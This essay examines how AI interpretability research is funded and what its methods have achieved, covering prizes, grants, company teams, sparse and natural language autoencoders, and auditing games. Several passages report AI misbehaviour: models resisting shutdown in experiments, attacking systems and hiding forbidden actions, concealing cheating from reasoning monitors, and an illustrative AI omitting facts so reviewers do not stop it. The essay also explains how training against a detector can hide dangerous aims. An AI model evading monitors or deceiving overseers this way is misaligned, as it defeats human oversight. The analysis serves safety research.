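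In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a new DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with NSF and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as partners. The plan had no budget of its own. A week later, Britain launched the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that started with £15 million, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted.

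UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60 in February 2026, by which time the fund had grown to £27 million. That is an average of £450,000 per project, or around two years of one researcher's time at the usual $300,000 a year. Interpretability was one of many subjects. AISI asked for cheaper ways to train sparse autoencoders and for methods that would still work on future models, while the examples it publicised included economics and the theory of training.

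In one of those examples, Eva Silverstein, a Stanford physicist known for her work on string theory, and her colleague Surya Ganguli are studying a method that could make the outcome of training more predictable. Yudkowsky wanted string theorists to work on alignment, and Silverstein is doing so on a grant of at most £1 million. But she had developed the method with another physicist before the grant, which pays for testing it on a larger scale. AISI didn't have to recruit her from a hedge fund, and it isn't clear that it could have.

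Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, made the most specific request. Its 2026 call offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, for one to three years, to find and correct deceptive behaviour in language models. Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that beat methods with no access to the weights. It ruled out work on better sparse autoencoders unless the researchers also tested whether they helped find or correct deception. These conditions address a problem seen in the auditing games, where the best tool was a better way of prompting. But Schmidt Sciences has to choose projects before anyone knows whether their tools will beat the alternatives.

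Schmidt Sciences called this a pilot and said it might invest significantly more if it saw signs of meaningful progress. Grantees can therefore compete for further funding without working unpaid. It also ran a wider programme on trustworthy AI the same spring, with grants of up to $5 million.

### Teams inside the AI companies

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have paid for interpretability research mainly by hiring people. They rarely say what it costs, but their published work gives some idea of the scale. In 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Outsiders could not have run either experiment, because neither company publishes these models' weights. Google DeepMind released a free collection of more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models that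 year. Producing them took about 15% as much computing as training the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

UK AISI told applicants that some interpretability work needs significant resources, and cited three Anthropic papers, from 2023, 2024 and 2025. A team of thirty at $300,000 each would cost $9 million a year, excluding computing, which is as much as NSF's entire award for the Deep Inference Fabric.

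A company can keep a team together for years, give it the newest models before release, and let researchers drop an approach without justifying the change to a grant panel. It can also change the team's direction at any time. In 2025 Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, which he presumably would not have needed to do if commercial incentives were enough. A company that studies its own product also has reasons not to publish everything it learns.

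The companies also fund researchers elsewhere. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it. About a fifth of the fund comes from one company whose models the research is meant to make safe. AISI says an independent panel assesses the full applications, but according to its *How to apply*, each funder may also score them by its own criteria.

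### Goodfire and private investors

Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024 to build interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The second round was about twice what DARPA had budgeted for Explainable AI up to 2020, and more than a hundred times the total for interpretability contests.

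Not all of the $150 million is research funding, because a start-up also has to pay for sales and customer support, and it may spend the money over several years. Its investors are betting that customers will pay for interpretability, including as a way to improve models, which isn't what Yudkowsky was worried about. They also have good reason to want the best methods kept private, like the inventors who preferred a patent to a prize from the Royal Society of Arts.

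Still, Goodfire can offer a physicist a salary now and shares that might be worth a great deal later. The shares are a little like a prize, since they pay well only if the work succeeds, but unlike someone competing for a prize, the employee is paid in the meantime. This is probably the closest thing interpretability has to an offer that can compete with hedge funds for people.

### Whether the money came first

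The table puts the main sums in order.

| Funder | Date | Money | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 2017–2021 | About $73 million up to 2020 | Explanations that help military users |
| NSF | May 2024 | $9 million | A shared platform for experiments inside large models |
| Open Philanthropy | Early 2025 | About $40 million across 21 areas | Technical AI safety, including interpretability |
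| UK AISI | Awards in February 2026 | £27 million for 60 projects | Alignment, including interpretability |
| Goodfire's investors | February 2026 | $150 million | A company selling interpretability |
| Schmidt Sciences | Proposals due May 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Detecting and correcting deception |

Most of this money arrived after mechanistic interpretability was already an active research field. Nanda and colleagues had explained the modular addition network by early 2023, and Anthropic published its first well-known results with sparse autoencoders later that year. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, held a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in July 2024. Open Philanthropy's call came seven months later. UK AISI asked researchers to make sparse autoencoders, an existing method, more efficient.

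The Alignment Project's own figures support the same conclusion. When applications closed on September 10, 2025, the fund had announced a little over £15 million. The other £12 million came after the 800 applications. A shortage of willing researchers can't have held this fund back, even if many of the applications were weak. The number of applications doesn't show how many applicants were new to alignment, or how many proposed work they would have done anyway.

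But the field had funding before these calls. Anthropic paid the salaries for much of the early work on transformers and sparse autoencoders, and Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for years before its 2025 call. The later grants followed results that earlier funding had helped to produce, so progress seems to have attracted funding as well as resulted from it. The dates do show that the large sums of 2025 and 2026 did not start the field's growth.

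Several other things happened at about the same time. ChatGPT made language models famous in late 2022, so students choosing a subject in 2023 were likely to notice them even without grants. Meta, Google and others released models whose weights anyone could download. Nanda's free software library, TransformerLens, let one person read and overwrite a small model's activations with a few lines of code. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for a few months, gave people a way into the field. Philanthropists paid for much of MATS, so it counts partly as an effect of funding. The open models mostly don't, since companies released them for their own reasons.

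The order of events suggests that cheap access mattered a great deal, because it changed what people without grants could do.

AISI could estimate the effect of its own grants fairly cheaply. It shortlisted 101 applicants and funded 60 of them. In two or three years it could check how many of the other 41 did the proposed work anyway. The more of them that had, the smaller the grants' counterfactual effect would be. The reviewers presumably picked the stronger proposals, so the fairest comparison would be between applicants who only just succeeded and those who only just failed. With 101 applicants the estimate would be rough, but still better evidence than anyone has for interpretability prizes.

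### What researchers need, and who can provide it

Computing is the easiest need for a grant to meet. Schmidt Sciences let applicants choose between money for computing and time on its own machines. Prize organisers can lend computing too, as the AIMO challenge did with its 10,000 GPU hours, but this is effectively a grant to contestants who might not win. AI agents are also changing the price of research. Wen and colleagues' agents did five days of alignment research for $18,000, and an average Alignment Project award would pay for about thirty such runs. A funder that can specify exactly what to measure may soon do better to buy computing and run the agents itself than to offer prizes or grants.

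Access to the newest models is much harder, and outside money doesn't help much. The Deep Inference Fabric and the Jane Street puzzle both relied on models with public weights. Even a billion-dollar prize wouldn't let outside researchers look inside GPT-4 unless OpenAI agreed. This limit matters less if Yudkowsky is right that much remains to be done on older models.

The clearest advantage of grants should be time, since a prize pays nothing until the end, but many grants are short. Schmidt Sciences offered one to three years, and even three is less than most doctorates. NSF and the Simons Foundation have given each team studying the theory of deep learning $10 million over five years, which is closer to the long support that Azoulay and his co-authors found so productive in biology. Funding can also stop without much warning. The UK government said in February 2026 that a second round of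 the Alignment Project was due to open, and AISI expected it that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. This would have hurt anyone who had left a job to prepare an application. The Clay Institute's million dollars, by comparison, stayed on offer for 26 years.

Grants also differ in how much failure they allow. Schmidt Sciences said that it was interested in negative results, such as finding that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats methods based on interpretability, and that progress meetings would not be evaluations. UK AISI is stricter. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researcher reports on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. This protects public money, but the researcher needs some savings or university support, and an unpromising project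 may continue because its milestones are already in the contract.

Grants and prizes both waste some effort. If each of the 740 or so unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project spent three working days on a first proposal, and the 41 rejected after shortlisting spent another two weeks, the lost time would be worth about $3 million at $150 an hour, or roughly a tenth of the money awarded. In the simple contest with ten equal entrants, people who don't win do nine tenths of the work. But a losing contestant has at least tried to solve the problem and may have learned something worth publishing, while a rejected proposal usually has no further use.

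Grants and prizes differ most in who gets a chance. UK AISI judges applicants partly on expertise, experience and track record, which is reasonable when spending public money but puts beginners at a disadvantage. The astrophysicist who found the Game of Life inside one of Jane Street's models had no record in interpretability and would have struggled to win such a grant. Jane Street didn't need to know who its entrants were. Open Philanthropy's short applications and small grants reach some people without a track record, but reviewers still have to guess from 300 words which applicants will do good work.

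## Whether more effort brings more understanding

Interpretability has already grown quickly, so there is some evidence about what extra effort achieves. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had recently grown to a couple of hundred people. Five years earlier it had only a handful. Since then, the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole networks, partly because progress disappointed them.

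### Newcomers and the people who would train them

Yudkowsky's billion dollars would pay about 330 people for a decade, which would more than double the field of 200 researchers Nanda described. If a quarter of those researchers have enough experience to supervise others, and each can take on four newcomers, they could train 200 people. The other 130 would have to work without close supervision or wait for the first group to finish training.

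Supervision matters because an interpretability experiment can look successful and mean very little. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how a team testing sparse autoencoders on more than a hundred classification problems was repeatedly misled by promising results, which disappeared when it looked hard for a simpler method to compare them with. The team included Nanda and the physicist Max Tegmark. A beginner working alone might have published the promising results without looking further.

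Still, outsiders and trainees have produced useful work. A student and an astrophysicist solved two of Jane Street's puzzles, and Slava Chalnev independently invented a method for translating activations into English that an Anthropic team also published. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program worked on a practical problem with sparse autoencoders, which list the active features for each token separately and so produce thousands of results for even a short conversation. They averaged the activations over each message and trained an autoencoder on the averages. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that an AI judge preferred the new features as a description of a message 77% of the time, but that the old features were better for picking out a message from a set of ten, with 95% accuracy against 74%. Anthropic calls these results preliminary.

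Some useful studies need little specialist knowledge. When experiments suggested that an AI model would resist being shut down before it finished some maths problems, Nanda worried that it might be protecting itself. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found it was trying to complete the task. The team then told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and the resistance fell to zero. Nanda told Wiblin anyone could have done this with an open model. He also admitted that his manager had suspected from the start that the result was uninteresting.

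These newcomers mostly had a well-defined problem, an experienced supervisor or a quick way to check their answers. There is less evidence that newcomers can choose good problems for themselves. A prize could help with this because a few experienced people can write problems for hundreds of entrants, though they have to choose those problems well. AI agents make their judgment more important, since an agent can run many experiments cheaply even if it cannot identify the ones worth running.

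### Whether anyone can explain a whole language model

Even very good researchers might fail if large networks have no explanation that people can use. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that they probably have none. They expect AI to be like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. They point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might have to fit into a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If an explanation that short covered everything the model did, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A summary could leave out rare cases, but these are often the dangerous ones.

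The argument about size counts against a one-paragraph explanation of everything, but it doesn't rule out one as long as an encyclopaedia, in which people or AI agents look up the part they need. Researchers can also explain one behaviour at a time. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer, because somebody looking for a hidden danger doesn't know which part to look up.

The essay, published by AI Frontiers, also lists methods that disappointed. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task. Those parts explained the model's behavior less well when the team slightly changed the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from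 more than a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent" and recommend putting fewer resources into it.

But the field was tiny for most of that decade, so its failures are weak evidence about what a billion dollars would do, although the disappointments continued after it grew. Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they prefer representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons without working out what each part does. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he is recommending his own work. A funder could accept Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument and still offer prizes for this broader kind of interpretability.

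### A simple classifier beats the favourite method

A test at Google DeepMind supports them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters. The standard method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total is high enough:

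score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

The researchers trained the probe's weights on labelled examples. For the autoencoder, they trained similar classifiers that used only one or a few features. They expected these to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier with only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up on accidents of wording.

The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different collections. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to answer something it should refuse. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capitals. The jailbreaks and disguises in the test did not appear in the training data.

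The measure was the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would get 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training prompts well. Classifiers with about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new prompts than the probe trained on the original activations. The reconstruction had apparently lost some of the information that the probe needed.

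Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of problems. Autoencoders outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods gave no consistent improvement.

The comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoder. The team had learned from its features that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and fixed this before training either kind of classifier. Without the fix, the linear probe might have learned to treat question marks as a sign that an example was harmless. Smith and colleagues also became unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should outperform the linear probe, since "harmful intent" may be a loose mixture of many concepts.

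Unlike a linear probe, an autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so it might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for. This was the original attraction of autoencoders, and the harmful-intent test provides little evidence about whether they can do it. But Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. They decided to deprioritize fundamental work on autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

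### The laboratories change their goals

By December 2025 the change had spread to the team's whole programme. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says the team had been disappointed by ambitious attempts, its own and other people's, to work out a network's full mechanism. Most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments. The team now starts from a safety problem and picks a smaller task that can show whether it is making progress, such as finding the hidden goal of a model trained to have one. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only when those fail.

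Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. The team had mainly aimed to break models into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that a complete account has proven difficult, and that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

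The difficulty of the old aim was only one reason for changing it. Anthropic's staff can often catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to know why.

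So these teams changed direction partly because they think time is short. Wiblin similarly summarises Nanda's view as being that the barriers are too great for deep and reliable understanding to arrive before companies deploy human-level AI. Somebody who expects more time could accept all the evidence and still fund the old programme. Their money might even have a larger counterfactual effect now because the companies are doing less of this work themselves, although that change also suggests the work is less likely to succeed.

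### The case for carrying on

Some researchers think it is a mistake to demand useful results too soon. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that planning for impact steers people away from the most important discoveries, which often come from curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would be used. This is a good argument for leaving some researchers alone, but a funder can't use it to tell who will make an important discovery and who is making no progress.

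Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, also defended the ambitious aim in late 2025. He and his colleagues had trained small language models in which most weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. This makes the network easier to understand from the start, though nobody has built a competitive model that way.

Nick Cammarata gives the most optimistic reply in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In a famous example from an image classifier, a car feature spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata, who found that example with Chris Olah in 2019, now thinks they misread it, because no later part of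 the network extracts the car feature from those neurons.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle to neurons expanding what they detect to include related cases. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then learned to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Cammarata also updated the design of the old image classifier without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version at least 99% were.

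Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire estimate that in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, about 90% of neuron responses have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. The new estimates are preliminary and depend on how strong a response must be to count and on what counts as one job. Goodfire also sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in favorable results.

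If the estimates are roughly right, they weaken the claim that a network has no parts people can understand. But knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how the network uses it. And 2–4% of a million neurons is 20,000 to 40,000, which is enough to contain something dangerous. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether Goodfire's methods work on models whose designs are secret.

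### What researchers can do now

Sceptics and optimists disagree less about what the field has already produced. Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the number of success stories was rising fast. In one of the best known, from the same year, Anthropic traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach the answer, Austin. Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

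Tracing produces complicated diagrams that only trained researchers can read. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that gives its results in English, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction:

score = 1 − (reconstruction error / variation in the activations).

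A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the text its method produced suggested Claude suspected a test in 16% of cases in one safety evaluation, though Claude never said so. The figure was 26% on a common set of coding problems, but below 1% in ordinary conversations. The method also helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

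Anthropic also tested the method in an auditing game in which a model had a hidden motive. Auditors who used it without seeing the training data did better than auditors with other interpretability tools, but they still usually failed. They found the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the others.

The texts are often wrong about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's measurements for Claude Opus 4.6, in which an AI judged claims against the passage the model was reading. Claims about the general theme were plausible 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. Researchers can catch an invented detail by looking at the passage, but they can't check a claim about the model's private reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

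The amount of computation required is another limit. The method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, reading every position in a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating 3 million tokens. In May Anthropic considered this impractical for monitoring a model throughout training. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though they were not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic does not appear to have published how often these monitors miss bad behaviour or raise false alarms, and outsiders can't judge how much the monitors add without those numbers.

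Other companies are starting to use interpretability in their safety work. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

### When a score attracts the research

Work on sparse autoencoders shows how money and effort can go into improving a convenient measure. Researchers can easily calculate how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations and how few features it uses, so they can publish a design that improves on earlier ones without showing that it helps anyone understand a model. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that newer designs had improved on these measures, but warns that the measures may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people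 care about. Korznikov and colleagues later found that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well while missing nearly all of the features planted in it.

Scores for how easy the features are to describe have a similar weakness. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which nearly every feature detects one pair of words, while a few incomprehensible features do almost all of the reconstruction. This autoencoder would score very well because its average feature is very easy to describe. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often, which would expose this flaw. They also want researchers to spend much less time improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and more time finding out why autoencoders fail on practical tasks.

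Natural language autoencoders have the same problem, because their training rewards reconstruction rather than truth. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports experiments on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Before the main stage of training, Claude wrote example explanations for the autoencoder to imitate. In one version it tried to make them sensible, and in another it tried to make every statement false.

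| | Sensible examples | False examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score before the main training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Reconstruction score afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two versions would have nearly tied in a contest scored on reconstruction, although one of them was almost always wrong. Their scores were probably close because both versions usually quote the last word of the passage correctly, which helps the second copy of the model far more than the rest of the explanation does. In the better version, training raised the score while making the explanations less plausible.

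The experiment covered one fairly old model and a small set of training texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that explanations became more informative, for instance about a user's occupation, during training on three Claude models. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since an explanation can convey more about some things while containing more false claims. They suggest that a funder should never pay for reconstruction alone.

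Researchers have corrected some of these mistakes without a prize. Google DeepMind's team published evidence against its own approach less than a year after releasing its large collection of autoencoders. Subhash Kantamneni, who led one of the critical studies, later helped develop natural language autoencoders at Anthropic. If a large prize for better autoencoders had been announced in 2024, with reconstruction as its score, it could have kept researchers working on that problem after evidence against the approach had appeared.

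Money can also go to a new idea before anyone has tested it properly. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If Cammarata is right, much of the research on autoencoders tried to untangle neurons that people could have studied directly. Otherwise, interpretability researchers may be about to misdirect their effort again, this time by studying neurons.

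Testing every method on a practical task, as Nanda proposes, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Finding a planted goal is also easy to score, but skill at it may not carry over to finding natural goals. Prize organizers could change the tasks every year and require entries to beat the best simple method. Smith and colleagues' harmful-intent test would have been a good first task, because most researchers could have understood what failure meant.

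### The bet on something new

Yudkowsky's Manifold question, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*, requires the pattern to be one that nobody knew in 2006, so a useful tool alone is not enough. Besides the exclusions described at the start, he ruled out learning rules borrowed from neuroscience and methods that classify an example by comparing it with similar ones.

In May 2026, with seven months left, traders betting play money gave it a 26% chance. That price reflects uncertainty about both what researchers will find and what Yudkowsky will accept, so it isn't an estimate of progress alone.

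The results above mostly seem to fall short of his standard. Claude's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin follow the kind of chain programmers could write by hand long before 2006. A feature that represents "this is a test" may be very useful, but the idea is familiar. The neurons Cammarata discusses also have recognisable functions, such as detecting "do it yourself". His account of how they acquire those functions might be new, but it describes how networks learn and doesn't explain how a language model holds a conversation.

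The question could therefore resolve "no" even though researchers have made progress. With more effort, they have developed better ways to identify what a model is representing at a given moment. They have learned much less about how the model combines those representations to write a joke or plan an argument, which is what Yudkowsky was asking about.

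## Whether more understanding would make AI safer

Even if prizes work as Yudkowsky hoped and researchers learn to look inside a model and tell whether it has a dangerous aim, somebody still has to act on what they find. Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that a clear warning would not be enough. Researchers could know that a moderately capable system plans to kill people without knowing how to build a more capable one that doesn't. And if one company refused to run such a system, another might release its own two years later.

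### Training against a detector

Developers who find a dangerous aim in a model will be tempted to train it away by scanning the model, training it to reduce whatever the scan detected, and repeating until the scan is clean. Yudkowsky objects that this partly removes the aim and partly makes it harder to detect. Training adjusts the weights in any direction that weakens the signal the scan detects. Removing the aim weakens that signal, but so does representing the same aim in a form the scan misses, and nothing in the training favours one over the other.

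Imagine 100 training runs. Sixty produce a harmless model, 36 produce a model with a dangerous aim that the detector recognises, and four produce one with an aim that it misses. Without a detector, 40% of the models are dangerous. Developers who discard every model that fails the scan keep 64, of which four, or about 6%, are dangerous. Developers who retrain the 36 failures instead end up with 100 models that pass. If a fraction h of the retrained models have hidden the aim instead of losing it, the dangerous share is

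(4 + 36h) / 100.

When h is a third, 16 of the 100 models are dangerous, which is much better than 40, but the detector can't find any of the 16. Discarding is safer whenever h is above about 6%, though it means paying for new training runs. The developers also can't measure h with the detector they have just trained against.

The argument assumes that the detector misses some forms of the aim and that training can produce them. If the detector recognised every form, h would be zero. The argument also assumes that developers train on the detector's output, or on something closely tied to it, and have no independent test in reserve. It doesn't assume that the model knows about the detector or tries to fool it.

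Today's tools seem likely to have blind spots, since most of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed over 90% of the features planted for them to find. The essay *Deep Deceptiveness* gives a reason to expect blind spots in better tools too. Because of how the world is, deceiving people often helps an AI get what it wants, so a good general reasoner can arrive at deception through steps that each look innocent. For example, an AI might learn that reviewers ask fewer questions about short reports, and that work finishes sooner when reviewers ask fewer questions. It could then leave out the one fact that would have made the reviewers stop it, without taking any step that looks like planning a lie.

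It is less clear how often training would hide an aim instead of removing it. The nearest measurement is from a small training run at Google in which a penalty accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61% less common, while the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Leaving a word out of a written explanation may be much easier than reorganising the activations behind it, so the results could be better with an interpretability tool.

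### Using the tool without training on it

The simplest reply to Yudkowsky is to keep the detector out of training. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it avoids training against the monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions, or using their output as a training signal. Google does use the monitors to find weaknesses in its training environments. If a monitor catches a model exploiting a badly written test, engineers can fix the test, which removes a cause of the behaviour as well as the sign of it.

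Using a tool to make any decision still puts some pressure on models. In the example above, discarding failures raised the share of hidden aims from four in 100 models to four in 64. But discarding a model uses only one yes-or-no result, while training against a detector may use its output at thousands of steps. thezvi thinks policies like Google's haven't yet put enough pressure on models to do much harm, although indirect pressure may be one reason their reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

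In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat it and scan it again, as a doctor does with an MRI. Yudkowsky's argument applies to this process if developers choose the treatment by its effect on the scan. Doctors don't usually face this problem because a drug acts on the disease, and nobody adjusts the drug thousands of times until the scan looks normal. AI developers could come closer to medical practice by choosing treatments, such as better training data, for reasons other than their effect on the scan, and by saving at least one detector for a final examination. If the model failed that examination, they would have to discard it or use the result to fix it, after which the detector would no longer be an independent test.

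Amodei also expects such examinations to become a key part of deciding how to release the most capable models. That requires a detector that catches most problems. Anthropic's auditors found a hidden motive at most 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders. If a detector caught 15% of the 40 dangerous models in the example, it would stop six and pass 94, of which 34, or 36%, would still be dangerous. That is hardly better than the 40% with no detector, and a clean result might make the developers less careful. A result that revealed a problem would be much more useful, provided that the company acted on it.

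Findings could also persuade people outside the company. Amodei complained in April 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, because nobody could catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. That left only theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable. A detector doesn't have to be very reliable to provide such evidence. If it misses nine dangerous models but finds the tenth, and researchers confirm the finding in other ways, that one case may be enough to persuade a government. This could also help with Yudkowsky's worry about a less careful rival, since a government can restrict every company in its country.

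Companies could also make false claims to governments, as Andreessen Horowitz did about the opacity of AI models. Amodei thought it was too early to mandate scans because nobody could yet specify what the law should require. He preferred a rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. This would let outsiders compare companies, but it wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model after a worrying scan.

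These uses favour different prizes. Entries for a release-test prize should be judged on how many planted problems the method misses, while a prize for public evidence should go to a single discovery in a real model that survives every attempt to refute it, even if the method usually finds nothing. In both cases the funder should permanently keep some test cases secret, because developers could train against a published test.

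### When understanding helps to build stronger systems

People who understand a machine can usually improve it. If interpretability makes AI more capable faster than it makes AI safer, a successful prize could do harm. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) raises this possibility. Segerie thinks capability has the advantage because progress on it is easy to measure, whereas nobody has a clear measure of safety.

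One of Segerie's two cases involves induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen. If the text contains "Harrison" followed by "clock" and "Harrison" comes up again, the heads raise the score for "clock". He reports that understanding these heads led to better architectures. A designer who knows about them can check in a small experiment whether a new kind of network can copy patterns before paying to train a large one.

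His other case concerns the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations in an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Engineers have used a very similar method to make models faster. If a 32-layer model has settled on half of its words by layer 16, it can skip the remaining layers for those words and do three quarters of the work on average. But Segerie notes that the paper on faster models doesn't cite the logit lens. The engineers may have had the idea independently, in which case the speedup would have happened without interpretability research.

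Two cases, one of them doubtful, are weak evidence of harm. Interpretability is also a tiny field compared with the work of making AI more capable, and people doing that work can find improvements without it. But the effect might grow as interpretability gets better. One commenter on Segerie's post suggested that researchers who could translate a network into a clear program might also get a much faster version of the same AI, and use the savings to build a bigger one, which they would then have to interpret too.

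Companies have a commercial reason to look for these improvements. Amodei said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a unique advantage, especially in industries that value explanations, and invited competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability themselves. If competitors did, the field would have more money, but more of it would go towards whatever customers pay for.

Goodfire has gone furthest in using interpretability to build models as well as inspect them. Alongside its February 2026 funding round, it announced a new line of research called Intentional Design, which its chief technology officer and chief scientist discussed on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI. The idea is to train a model partly through its internals. Ordinary training measures only how wrong the output is. A simple way to include the internals is to minimise

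output error + λ × activity of an unwanted feature,

where λ sets how much the feature matters. This could fill the gap that Yudkowsky pointed out between reading a model and making it the way one wants. With output training alone, a developer who wants a model to stop inventing facts can only correct its answers. With a feature that becomes active when the model is guessing, the developer can try to change what goes on before the answer.

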